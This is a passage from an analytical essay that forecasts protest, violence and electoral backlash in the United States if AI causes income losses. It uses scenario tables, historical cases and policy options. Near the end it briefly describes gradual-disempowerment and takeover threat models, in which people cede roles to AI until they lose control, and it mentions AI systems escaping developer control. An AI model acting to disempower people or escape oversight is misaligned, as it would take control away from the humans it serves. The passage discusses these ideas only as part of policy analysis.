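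Redl and Hlatshwayo found that current unrest was the best predictor of unrest a year later, followed by food price inflation and mobile phone use. Phones may help people to organise, or they may just help news of unrest to get out. The indicators were ranked by Shapley values, which divide the credit for each prediction among the indicators used to make it. A high value means that an indicator improved the predictions, whether or not it causes unrest. The data end in 2020, so they include no case of mass job losses from AI. A forecaster can use the study as a starting point, but not to estimate how much unrest AI would add.

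### What a warning is worth

Suppose one country in ten has unrest in a typical year (the base rate), and a warning system correctly predicts two-thirds of the cases with unrest and two-thirds of the quiet ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 have unrest, and the system flags 67 of them. It also flags 300 of the 900 quiet cases. Of the 367 warnings, 67 are correct, so a warning raises the probability of unrest from 10% to about 18%. If there is no warning, the probability falls to about 5%.

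The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The warning is twice as common before unrest as before calm, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports a much better score. It covers 265 countries and territories from 2000 to 2023, and 11.4% of its country-years had an instability event. Its best model would, 95% of the time, give a randomly chosen country-year with an event a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without. That corresponds very roughly to classifying 88% of each kind correctly.

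| How often the system is right | Probability of unrest after a warning | Probability without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 67% | 18% | 5% |
| 88% | 45% | 1.5% |

Even the better system would therefore give more false alarms than correct warnings at a base rate of 10%. Its main predictors were population, income per head, the quality of government and unstable inflation. The first three change slowly, so a model can score well by ranking chronically unstable countries above stable ones. That ranking is little help in predicting whether a rich democracy will stay calm next year.

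Short-range questions about a sudden rise are no easier. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested AI forecasters on 40 questions about conflict events, such as whether Sri Lanka would have more protests over 30 days than its average for the previous year. Half the questions were about any increase and half were about a tenfold increase. The increase happened in only five of the 40 cases, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87.5% of the time.

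Forecasts improve once unrest has begun. In Bangladesh in 2024, students protested against a quota that reserved many government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters, and the movement brought down the prime minister within weeks. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that two models could predict the next day's protests well. The strongest predictor was violence by the authorities or other organised groups to break up a protest, followed by the number of recent events and deaths. The evidence comes from one revolution, studied after it succeeded, but it does show that educated young people without jobs can start a mass movement when they can blame a government decision for keeping them out of work.

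Online posts may also help forecast unrest if they discuss plans to protest. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes earlier work by Weber and colleagues on Twitter messages during the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Messages about an upcoming protest were a useful sign of one, but the overall volume of political messages was not. A forecaster watching for unrest over AI should therefore give more weight to calls to gather on a specific date than to a large number of angry posts.

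### Existing judgements about AI

Joachim Voth doubts that AI will cause a collective revolt, because the people who stand to lose from it have too little in common. Wyler quotes him as saying that large-scale job losses "have not occurred – and perhaps they never will". Without such losses, the present calm does not test his view. The Yellow Vests challenge it, because they had different jobs and politics but united over one expense. A cut to unemployment benefits could likewise unite people from many occupations.

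Some terrorism researchers are more pessimistic. They argue that AI is creating conditions that have led to political violence before: concentrated harm, few ways to remedy it, and visible targets. AI spreads a decision among developers, managers and software, so people harmed by the decision cannot tell who made it. Their anger may then turn on targets they can see, such as a chief executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself.

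In Russia in the 1990s, the same kind of confusion seems to have kept unpaid workers quiet. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different acts. Protesters with a demand need somebody who can meet it, so AI may make mass protest harder to organise while still provoking attacks by individuals, who need only a symbolic target. The pessimistic argument has not yet been tested, because it gives no rates or dates and the attacks its supporters can point to had already happened when it was made.

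In September 2025, analysts at the risk-intelligence company RANE wrote that AI was very likely to provoke violence in the coming years. They expected mostly property damage, especially to exposed equipment and driverless vehicles, because data centres are well guarded. They also thought that an attempt to assassinate somebody linked to AI was only a matter of time, and that lone attackers would be less reluctant to hurt people than organised cells. The shots at an Indianapolis councillor's house and the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home came seven months later.

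RANE's analysts were right about the kind of target and, as far as anyone knows, about lone attackers. But they named job losses as the most predictable source of anger, and neither attack had a known link to lost work. They also gave no date or probability, so several more years without an attack would not have proved them wrong. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) records similar official warnings in May, after the attacks.

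In *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, Weinberg thinks job losses are the most likely cause of sustained mass protest over AI. Worries about privacy and false information have been in the news for years without leading to sustained protest. Even the largest American climate marches, such as one of 400,000 people in New York in 2014, lasted only a day. Job losses would affect supporters of both parties and people at every income level. Weinberg expects a large reaction only if the losses are deep and lasting and the government does little. If AI spreads slowly, scattered strikes may never grow into a movement.

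He also recalls the early 1960s, when many Americans feared that automation would keep unemployment high after a recession. A presidential commission recommended income guarantees and government jobs, but unemployment fell fairly quickly. The episode is a useful example of job fears that did not lead to unrest, and a reason not to read much into polls about jobs that people have not yet lost. Weinberg's forecast is still untested because the deep losses it depends on have not occurred.

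Other forecasters worry most about educated people. Small Wars Journal (2025) published an argument that AI could cause the state to break down by displacing professionals whom earlier technologies had not displaced. This resembles Peter Turchin's theory that instability comes partly from "elite overproduction", meaning that more people expect elite positions than a society can provide. According to Fortune (2024), Turchin forecast in 2010 that instability in the United States and Western Europe would rise through the end of the decade.

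Turchin's forecast has been tested, and its timing was good. But it was a single forecast for a whole decade, and the American protests of 2020 were about racism and the police, so their demands support his theory less than their timing does. A critique in Mounk's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the theory "conceptually confused and empirically false". One success is too little evidence for predicting a revolt of unemployed professionals.

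### How fast incomes might fall

The speed of the loss depends first on how soon AI can do most paid work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047.

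Employers could cut many jobs before AI meets such a demanding standard. The panel may also be too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

Even very capable AI may take years to affect employment. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that economists gave a 14% chance of extremely rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and manages as well as a highly competent chief executive. In that case, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. That fall is equivalent to nearly 10 million people, though population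 ageing would account for part of it.

The economists' forecasts for this scenario varied widely, with labour force participation in 2030 ranging from 54.7% to 62.3%, according to HCAMag, a human-resources magazine. The lower figure would mean about 22 million fewer people in the labour force. The economists expected unemployment of only about 6%, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. A forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate would therefore miss most of the loss.

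Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expect slower change. The site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows American employment 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035, with unemployment among new graduates nearly doubling between 2025 and 2035. One forecaster points out that photo-processing jobs took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had already made most of that work obsolete. New firms that rely on AI may likewise need several years to drive out older ones.

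Governments may not prepare for the loss. Almost 72% of the economists supported a large retraining programme, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. They expected it to return about 2.76 million people to the labour force if AI progressed rapidly, less than a third of the fall they forecast.

### A conditional forecast for the United States

The forecast uses three scenarios, in which income loss is slow, fast or very fast. The slow scenario is close to what Metaculus forecasters expect by 2035, and the fast scenario is close to the economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress. In the very fast scenario, job losses are as large as those of April 2020, but the jobs do not come back.

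| Scenario | Jobs lost to AI, after subtracting new ones | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Up to 6 million | Ten years |
| Fast | About 10 million | Five years |
| Very fast | 20 million or more | Two years |

Strong relief here means that benefits replace at least two-thirds of lost pay for as long as a person is out of work, and that freelancers and new graduates can claim them. Weak relief is close to the normal American system, which replaces about half of a typical worker's pay for up to six months and excludes most freelancers.

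The four outcomes are:

- **Electoral backlash:** a party that makes restricting or taxing AI a central promise wins the presidency or a chamber of Congress.
- **Mass protest:** at least 1.5 million people join protests within a month, mainly over AI and lost income. This is about the same share of the population as joined the Yellow Vests on their first day.
- **Isolated violence:** at least one person attacks somebody, or a company's property, and gives work lost to AI as a reason.
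- **Sustained riots:** people riot in five or more cities on at least seven days in a month, mainly over AI or lost income.

The table gives the author's estimates of the chance of each outcome in the first five years of the income loss. These are judgements based on past cases, not outputs of a statistical model.

| Speed of loss | Relief | Electoral backlash | Mass protest | Isolated violence | Sustained riots |
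|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Strong | 20–40% | 1–4% | 40–70% | Up to 1% |
| Slow | Weak | 25–50% | 2–8% | 50–80% | Up to 2% |
| Fast | Strong | 40–65% | 5–15% | 65–90% | 1–3% |
| Fast | Weak | 50–75% | 10–30% | 75–95% | 3–10% |
| Very fast | Strong | 50–75% | 10–30% | 75–95% | 3–10% |
| Very fast | Weak | 60–85% | 30–60% | 85–98% | 10–30% |

The estimates for electoral backlash are high even for a slow loss of income, because small losses have moved votes before. London cites research by David Autor and colleagues on American areas that competed with Chinese imports. Being at the 75th percentile of exposure rather than the 25th lowered the employed share of an area's population by only about 0.8 percentage points, but more exposed districts were 13.2 points more likely to elect a conservative Republican. Opposition to AI is already an election issue too. Cameron reports that some candidates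 who had supported data centres ran into difficulty in 2026.

Relief changes this column only modestly. Voters in East Germany turned away from the established parties despite generous support, and Jacobs cites research by Gingrich suggesting that welfare spending did little to soften earlier political reactions to new technology. The column leaves out people who lose work to AI and vote against immigrants or imports instead. The total effect on elections could therefore be larger than these figures suggest, while the effect on AI policy is smaller.

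Mass protest is much less likely than a change in votes. The best American comparison for a fast loss of income is the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, when employers cut nearly nine million jobs in about two years. The government had rescued the banks, so people could easily see who had gained. Voters gave the House of Representatives to the opposition in 2010, but the Occupy movement began only in September 2011 and never drew close to 1.5 million protesters in a month. Congress had extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states, which may have helped to limit protest.

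The estimates for a very fast loss are higher because it would reach so many households at once. With weak relief, many people would also run out of benefits within months of each other. Even then, the range starts at 30%, because Marienthal and most of Russia's unpaid workers stayed quiet after losses at least as severe. The figures for strong relief are about half those for weak relief, which matches the more favourable end of the evidence from English poor relief. The true difference may therefore be smaller.

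Isolated violence is likely in nearly every row because it takes very few people. The slow estimates do not go above 80% because an attack counts only if the attacker gives lost work as a reason, and nobody is known to have done so in the attacks of spring 2026. Better benefits would probably help less here, since they may not reach or satisfy the few people inclined to violence.

Sustained riots over lost income have almost no precedent in the modern United States. Of the twelve five-year periods between 1965 and 2025, at least two had riots in many cities, but those riots were mainly about race and policing. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough probability for something that has never happened, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

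(0 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 7%

This figure is too high for a slow loss, which would resemble several of those twelve periods, but it is a reasonable middle value for a fast loss with weak relief. The figures for a very fast loss are higher because no period in the record had a permanent loss on that scale.

Suppose that over the next five years there is an 85% chance of a slow loss or none, a 12% chance of a fast loss and a 3% chance of a very fast one, and a 70% chance that relief is weak. These probabilities are also the author's estimates. Using the middle of each range gives about a 7% chance of mass protest and a 2% chance of sustained riots. The two faster scenarios together have only a 15% chance, but they account for nearly half the risk of mass protest and more than half the risk of riots.

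The table assumes that relief stays the same, so it leaves out the extra risk of protest if Congress paid generous benefits and then withdrew them. The estimates also apply only to the United States. The protest estimates would need to be higher for France, where people protest more readily.

### Indicators to watch

The following signs would justify moving the estimates up or down. Past cases support the direction of each one better than its size.

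| Indicator | Change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployment by place | Rises sharply in particular towns or districts | Raises electoral backlash; raises protest if the losers know one another |
| People who have used up their benefits | Rises while few employers are hiring | Raises protest and electoral backlash |
| Benefit cuts | Government announces a date | Raises protest, perhaps before the cut takes effect |
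| Labour-force participation among people aged 25 to 54 | Falls while unemployment stays low | Points to a hidden loss and a faster scenario |
| Unemployment among new graduates | Rises well above its usual gap with other workers | Raises electoral backlash; effect on protest uncertain |
| Hiring in jobs that AI can't yet do | Rises, at pay close to what people lost | Lowers every estimate |
| Food and electricity prices | Jump at the same time as layoffs | Raises protest and riots |
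| Profits of firms that replace staff with AI | Rise soon after large layoffs | Raises protest, if people blame the firms |
| Online calls to gather | Name a date, a place and a demand | Raises protest within days or weeks |
| Recent protests over jobs | Grow, or win a concession | Raises further protest |
| Police violence against early protesters | Increases | Raises protest the next day, though lasting repression may reduce it |
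| Courts, unions and elections | Give people who lost work a real remedy | Lowers protest and probably violence |

Workforce participation is a better measure than unemployment here, but people also leave work to study, retire early or care for relatives. The figures for people aged 25 to 54 exclude most students and pensioners. A fall in this age group that also appears in occupations where firms have adopted AI would be much stronger evidence of income loss from AI than a fall in the national total.

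A forecaster can update the table's estimates using odds. The middle estimate for mass protest after a fast income loss with weak relief is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a sign is twice as common before mass protest as otherwise, seeing it changes the odds to 2 to 4 and raises the probability to 33%. A second sign of equal strength would raise it to 50%, but only if it carried separate information. The number of long-term unemployed and the number of people who have used up their benefits usually rise together, because the same people move from one group to the other, so doubling the odds for each would count much of the evidence twice.

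## How unrest could change the governance of AI

A government facing mass protests over lost incomes can make concessions, suppress the protests or wait for them to fade. Economists have studied this choice mainly by asking why rich elites gave poorer people the vote. Their answer helps us judge how unrest might affect AI policy.

### When rulers concede

In the nineteenth century, the elites of Western Europe extended the vote to people who were likely to tax them more heavily. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did it mainly to prevent revolution. In a simplified version of the argument, rulers make a reform when

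C < p × L and C < R

where C is what the reform costs them, p is the chance of a successful revolt if they do nothing, L is what they would lose in it and R is the cost of repression that would stop it. Suppose an elite owns 100 and has a 20% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 20. If a reform costs 12 and repression costs 15, the elite will reform. If repression costs only 8, it will repress. If the chance of revolt is 10% and repression still costs 15, it will do nothing, because the expected loss of 10 is less than either.

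Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people votes rather than money because people don't trust a promise of money if the threat behind it will soon disappear. Suppose the poor would gain 5 a year from a revolution, and the elite can pay them up to 10 in any year when they are able to revolt but will pay nothing in other years. If the poor can revolt nine years in ten, they can expect about 9 a year and have no reason to revolt. If they can revolt only one year in ten, they can expect about 1 a year, so they will revolt while they have the chance unless the elite offers something it cannot take back, such as the vote. A working class that stays well organised may therefore get benefits instead of political rights. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

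Small concessions can also backfire. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) consider a government whose strength the poor cannot observe. A modest reform may convince the poor that the government is weak and encourage them to demand more, so the government may choose either repression or full democracy instead. Repression is more likely where inequality is high, because the rich then have more to lose from democracy. The paper cites Tocqueville's view that Louis XVI made a mistake in calling the Estates General in 1789.

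Most adults in rich democracies can already vote, so a government there would have to offer some other concession that is hard to reverse. Elected politicians can also lose office long before they face a revolution, so they may concede sooner than the elites in the model.

### Evidence that unrest changes policy

The Swing riots of 1830 and 1831 mostly took place between two general elections. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local differences. The share was 5.2 points higher in constituencies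 with at least twelve riots than in those with one or none. The riots had no clear link with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

Across England, the reformers' share rose 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but their estimated effect of 5.2 points is only 38% of it, and that estimate compares the places with the most and fewest riots. They also estimated the effect using walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, near where the riots began, as an instrumental variable. This method and a comparison of matched constituencies gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise.

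*Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh, 2024) attributes the larger instrumental estimates to the assumption that each riot had the same effect everywhere. It concludes that the historical evidence does not show that the riots got the Reform Bill passed or that fear of revolution moved voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill survived 302 to 301. It finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part, and that some members backed reform because their counties would gain seats. The riots probably won the reformers some seats, but it is unclear how many.

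The labourers who rioted gained little from the Reform Act of 1832. It gave the vote to more property owners and better-off tenants, but not to labourers. Income inequality in England and Wales kept rising for decades. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871.

Aidt and Leon (2014), in *The Democratic Window of Opportunity*, looked for similar effects in 41 African countries between 1990 and 2007. They used drought, defined as rainfall in the lowest fifth of years, as an instrument for riots. The chance that a country's system of government would begin to change was normally 5.7% a year, and a drought added 16.7 percentage points through its effect on riots. Of the 43 changes in the data, 36 were towards democracy, and 28 involved concessions by the government. In Togo in 1991, after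 months of clashes, President Eyadéma legalised opposition parties and agreed to a national conference. The opposition, fearing fraud, boycotted a later election, which he won with 96% of the vote.

The size of this effect is doubtful. For the same increase in rioting, the instrumental method gives an effect about thirty times as large as the simple comparison, and drought is a weak predictor of riots. Drought may also bring political change without riots. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa improved by 0.9 percentage points after a temporary 1% fall in income. One explanation is that people who are earning less have less to lose by challenging a government. Aidt and Leon allowed for economic growth, but official figures miss much of what poor households earn.

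Unrest can also change economic policy without changing who rules. In *Public Policy, Price Shocks, and Conflict*, Carter and Bates (2011) studied about 30 developing countries from 1961 to 2001 and measured whether government policy favoured farmers or people in cities who bought food. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, policy shifted by about one standard deviation towards city consumers. Unrest helped to predict later policy, but something else could have caused both. The concessions to city consumers lowered the prices farmers got for their crops. Unrest over AI could likewise lead governments to help people who can disrupt a capital city and leave others worse off.

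### Income support and public ownership

The most direct concession would be to replace lost pay. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes a bill to create such a fund, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in September 2026. New taxes on AI and digital advertising, paid by the largest technology companies, would fund programmes for workers and higher unemployment benefits. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, Kelly will have to reintroduce it.

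A later Congress could cut these benefits, and if the protests had ended by then, workers could do little to stop it. A public fund that held shares in AI companies and paid every citizen a dividend might be harder to take away. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who reduce it face angry voters. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists public ownership among the options for American governments. The US government took a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it did so to support domestic manufacturing, and citizens receive no dividend from it.

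### Taxes on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that income support would leave firms with the same incentive to replace too many workers. In their model, a firm that automates a job keeps all the savings, but the worker who loses the job spends less at every firm in the industry.

Suppose a task costs 100 when a worker does it and 30 when AI does it, so automating it saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay. Each lost job then reduces the industry's sales by 35. With seven equal firms, the one that automates bears 5 of this loss and its rivals bear 30. Automation also gets harder as firms run out of easy tasks. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but all seven would make more profit if they stopped at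 35%. No firm will stop there alone, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would give up the savings from automating further.

A tax of 30 on each automated task would make a firm pay for the loss it causes its rivals, and bring automation down to 35%. A universal basic income would not reduce automation, because it doesn't change what a firm saves by automating one more task. A tax on profits wouldn't either, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Retraining would partly help by raising the income that displaced workers recover.

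The model depends on strong assumptions. In its basic version, falling demand lowers prices but never the quantity of goods that firms sell. The model counts those lower prices as a loss to firms but leaves out the gain to buyers. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this later. A government worried mainly about unrest might still prefer income support, which reaches people who have already lost their jobs.

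Congress has not adopted such a tax. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals ranging from a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to one on the energy data centres use. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a House bill on mass unemployment caused by AI. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the bill's token tax would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. This bill also lapses in January unless Congress passes it. A token tax would apply to a student's chatbot as well as to software that replaces a clerk, so it is only a rough substitute for the tax in the model.

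### Limits on data centres and deployment

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertisements that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Data centres were one of many issues in these races, so the results do not show how many votes they changed.

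The new governors take office in January 2027, so their promises are not yet policy. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called on the outgoing governor to impose a statewide moratorium until the legislature, which meets in January, could pass restrictions. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expect the Democratic victories to slow construction.

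Governments can also limit which jobs AI may do. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025, and state officials said the law would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients. Such laws are easiest to pass for licensed professionals, who, unlike call-centre workers and copywriters, are organised and can point to a risk to the public.

### Policing and surveillance

AI could make repression cheaper by helping police identify people in a crowd, read their messages and predict where they will gather. In the example above, cutting the cost of repression from 15 to 8 changed the elite's choice from reform to repression. AI could also make governments less cautious, because they could arrest a few organisers without sending troops against a crowd.

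Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects in serious crimes. The United States has no equivalent federal ban. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing federal task forces to investigate organised political violence, and it lists "anti-capitalism" among the beliefs behind that violence. The memorandum, which took effect without a vote in Congress, was not about AI, but officials could apply it to groups that oppose AI companies, especially after the attacks of spring 2026.

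### Parties that promise protection

A party can also use people's anger about AI to win support for the rest of its programme. In Texas, Democrats linked data centres to the state's finances. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which campaigners expect to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Ruddock quotes an organiser who says rural voters noticed that officials were closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. The exemption is still in force, and Talarico cannot vote on it as a US senator because the state legislature decides.

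Ending the exemption would raise money but would not bring back anyone's job. A right-wing party could instead offer displaced workers limits on immigration, which American workers in easily automated jobs already tend to favour. With either policy, a party might gain from the anger for years without having to change how companies use AI.

### What backlash would do to rules on catastrophic risk

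Many supporters of strict AI rules worry less about jobs than about catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. A backlash over incomes could help them, because politicians who campaigned against data centres may be more willing to regulate AI companies. Permits for data centres could require operators to report how much computing power they have and who uses it, which would help a safety regulator find the largest training projects.

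But most of the measures that would respond to anger over jobs or electricity bills do little about catastrophic risk:

| Measure | Effect on lost income | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment benefits | Replaces part of it | None directly |
| Tax on automated tasks | Slows layoffs and raises money | Small, since it does not target dangerous systems |
| Local ban on data centres | Very little | Slows development only if companies can't build elsewhere |
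| Ban on AI in certain jobs | Protects those jobs | Small, since developers can still train the same models |
| Safety tests before release | May delay some losses | Direct |

A local ban on data centers works well against noise, because the noise stays near the building. But a powerful model can cause harm far from where it was trained, so a ban in Ohio achieves little against that danger if the developer trains the same model in another state or in the Persian Gulf. The move could even increase the danger if the new host government supervised the developer less closely.

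Hostility could also make AI companies more secretive. After the shooting in Indianapolis and the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, they have good reason to hide addresses and staff names. They may become reluctant to publish forecasts of job losses or worrying safety test results, which opponents could quote against them. Violence by people who fear human extinction would make it easier to dismiss peaceful campaigners with the same fear.

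Safety rules can pass without unrest, as they did in September 2025, when California adopted a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Unrest might speed up further rules if their supporters had a bill ready. For example, the Whigs had wanted limited parliamentary reform long before the Swing riots, and the law that followed reflected the Whigs' aims more than the labourers'. Without a bill ready, legislators would probably spend their time on electricity bills, building permits and job protection, which more voters are asking for. Backlash therefore seems more likely to delay or dilute rules on catastrophic risk than to strengthen them, although this is a judgement and no past case tests it directly.

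### If workers lose their leverage

Governments have needed workers to pay taxes, run the economy and serve in the army and the police. If AI could do nearly all of this work, rulers might have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which governments that rely on oil revenue neglect their citizens. A related argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden AI takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme version, in which people hand over economic, political and social roles to AI one after another until humanity is permanently powerless or extinct.

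In terms of the inequality, AI could reduce both the expected loss from revolt and the cost of repression while leaving the cost of reform unchanged. Rulers would lose nothing from a strike by people whose work machines can do, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire. Suppose reform costs 12, while the expected loss from revolt falls from 20 to 4 and the cost of repression falls from 15 to 5. The elite would have made the reform before, but now it can ignore the protest, because the expected loss from revolt is smaller than the cost of either reform or repression.

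Workers who expect this to happen would do best to bargain early, while employers still need them, and to ask for something permanent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, temporary payments are inadequate when the threat that prompts them will soon fade. But workers would have to act before most of them had lost anything, and so far few Americans expect to lose their own job to AI.

One reply is that people without jobs can still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth, whereas many oil states with weaker institutions have neglected their citizens. This suggests that a country's institutions at the time it becomes rich matter more than whether its government needs workers. The reply is less reassuring about autocracies, or about a democracy whose leaders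 could ignore an election because the police and army no longer depended on people's consent.

Another reply is that companies need customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows why this may not protect workers, because each firm still gains from laying off workers even though every firm can see that layoffs reduce demand. Owners and governments could also buy much of what an automated economy produced.

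People can also exert pressure without withholding their labour. English food rioters won lower prices by threatening property and stopping grain, and the Yellow Vests won concessions largely by blocking roads. Unemployed people can use the same tactics, unless surveillance lets the police stop them before they gather. Some workers, such as the electricians who maintain data centres, would keep their leverage for a long time, though they would not necessarily use it on behalf of everyone else. Russian miners had similar leverage in 1998, when they could get the government's attention but most unpaid workers could not.

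The leverage argument is therefore more convincing for a distant future in which AI can also do the work of soldiers and police than for the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does not expect AI to master even non-physical work until about 2050, and policing and soldiering are largely physical. But the laws governments pass before then on surveillance and public ownership could determine how much power people keep when their work is no longer needed.
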